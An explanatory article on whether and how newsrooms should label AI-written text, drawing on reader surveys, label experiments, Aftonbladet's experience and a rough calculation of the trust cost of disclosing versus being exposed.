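People tend to say they want to be told about AI use. OpenNews reports that in a 2025 University of Minnesota survey of 1,128 people, 52% said it was "very important" that newsrooms disclose the use of AI to write article text, even when humans had verified the information. The EU's exemption therefore removes the duty to label AI-written text in a case where about half of those respondents considered disclosure very important.

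In a Pew Research Center poll in the spring of 2025, about half of American adults said that AI would have a negative effect on news over the next 20 years, and 10% expected a positive one, according to TheWrap.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with different ways of making news. 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a journalist.

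Adding human oversight to mostly AI-made news raised the share of survey respondents who were comfortable with it by nine percentage points. Putting a journalist in charge of the work raised the share by another 22 points. People seem to care more about who does the work than about whether someone checks it afterwards, though the survey question didn't specify what the oversight involved. Only a third of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, so some may not have expected much from oversight.

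### What experiments find

Surveys measure people's views of AI news in general. In an experiment, researchers can isolate a label's effect on trust by showing some people a text with the label and others the same text without it.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested how American readers respond to AI labels on real AI-generated news articles in a 2025 study, *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* On average, readers trusted the news less when it had a label, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Most of the drop came from people who trusted the news more to begin with and knew more about journalism, who are probably the readers a newspaper most wants to keep. Most of the drop disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it.

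The wording of the label matters too. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A second experiment suggested that this happened because readers assumed AI had done everything. When the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part, the label had a much smaller effect.

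That finding supports labels that describe what AI did and what journalists did. A newspaper that puts "AI-generated" on a story its reporter researched and checked may lose trust because readers wrongly assume AI did that work.

Gilardi and colleagues (2024) gave 599 people in Switzerland articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or written entirely by AI. Participants rated all three kinds as equally good. After the researchers told the two AI groups how their articles had been made, those groups were more willing to continue reading than the group with human-written articles. But they were no more willing to read AI news in the future, so curiosity may explain the result.

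Less evidence exists on how readers respond when a newsroom says that a person checked the text. OpenNews cites a 2026 study suggesting that a publication gains credibility by promising not to publish AI text without rigorous verification and editing. But that promise is part of a general policy, and a note on a single story could have a different effect. Such a note may also reassure readers more than the check deserves, because they can't see how careful the editor was.

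These experiments mostly measure participants' immediate reactions to a few texts from a source they didn't choose. They can't show how a subscriber would react after a year of seeing the same label every morning.

### What Aftonbladet's readers objected to

Martin Schori, then deputy publisher of Aftonbladet, told Langer in February 2026 that the newspaper's readers complained when a footnote said AI had at least partly generated an article. Some argued that they could already get AI summaries from Google and said "we come to you because we don't want that."

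The same newspaper's chatbot was answering around 50,000 questions a day. On the day of the 2024 American election, people asked the paper's special election chatbot 600,000 questions. Schori said readers also accepted AI summaries, personalised updates and synthetic voices that read articles aloud as part of the normal service. Langer concludes that readers accept AI when it helps deliver journalism but not when it writes the articles.

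That explanation is plausible, but the footnote could account for part of the difference. Schori describes complaints about articles that told readers AI had helped write them. Aftonbladet doesn't appear to have published similar articles without the footnote to see whether anyone objected to the writing itself. People also choose to open a chatbot, but they come across the footnote in an article they expected a journalist to have written. The readers who complain may not be typical of an audience of more than 3.5 million a day.

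Dagbladet's AI-drafted stories were already popular in January 2025, when its rules still required labels. That doesn't show that readers approve of AI writing, because people can sincerely object to AI news in a survey and still read a story whose headline interests them. Clicks also don't show whether readers noticed the label or what they thought of it.

Aftonbladet took the complaints seriously. It has tools that produce what Schori called "perfect rewrites" of press releases but makes little use of them, because he doubts readers want many AI-written articles. He thinks the newspaper may do better by making its journalists more prominent.

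### Does it pay to keep quiet?

A publisher that labels AI text may lose some trust immediately, but one that says nothing risks losing more if readers find out. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI at work, including professors, managers and investment funds. Those who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those who didn't mention it, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed it. The experiments weren't about newspapers, so both effects could be larger or smaller there.

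Suppose a label lowers trust in a newspaper by two points on some scale, and being caught without one would lower it by 20. Omitting the label then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. For a single story, the chance is probably much lower. But if each unlabelled story had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a scandal, a newspaper that published 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one. A scandal would also give readers a reason to doubt the newspaper's other stories, whereas a label affects trust in the story that carries it.

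Outsiders may discover that a story was written by AI even when its publisher didn't know. In August 2025, Business Insider removed two freelance essays published under the name "Margaux Blanchard" after learning that they appeared to be the work of AI. Some readers may avoid the stories it now publishes under its AI News Desk byline, but the site can't be accused of hiding them because the byline discloses the use of AI.

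This calculation covers only the publisher's interests. Readers also need to know how much to rely on what they are reading, and the most useful thing to tell them is whether anyone checked it. A label such as "Software wrote this summary of our article, and no editor read it before publication" gives readers a reason to open the full story before acting on the summary. "AI may have been used in producing this content" is too vague to help them because it could describe almost anything on the site.

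When a person has checked the text, the newsroom can add a note explaining what AI did and who approved the result, with a link to the sources. The findings on headlines and source lists suggest that such a note would reduce trust less than a label that says only "AI-generated". A spelling correction doesn't need a note. The newsroom should claim a human check only when it has a record of one, because a reader who finds an obvious error in a story marked "checked by an editor" has reason to distrust that note on other stories too.
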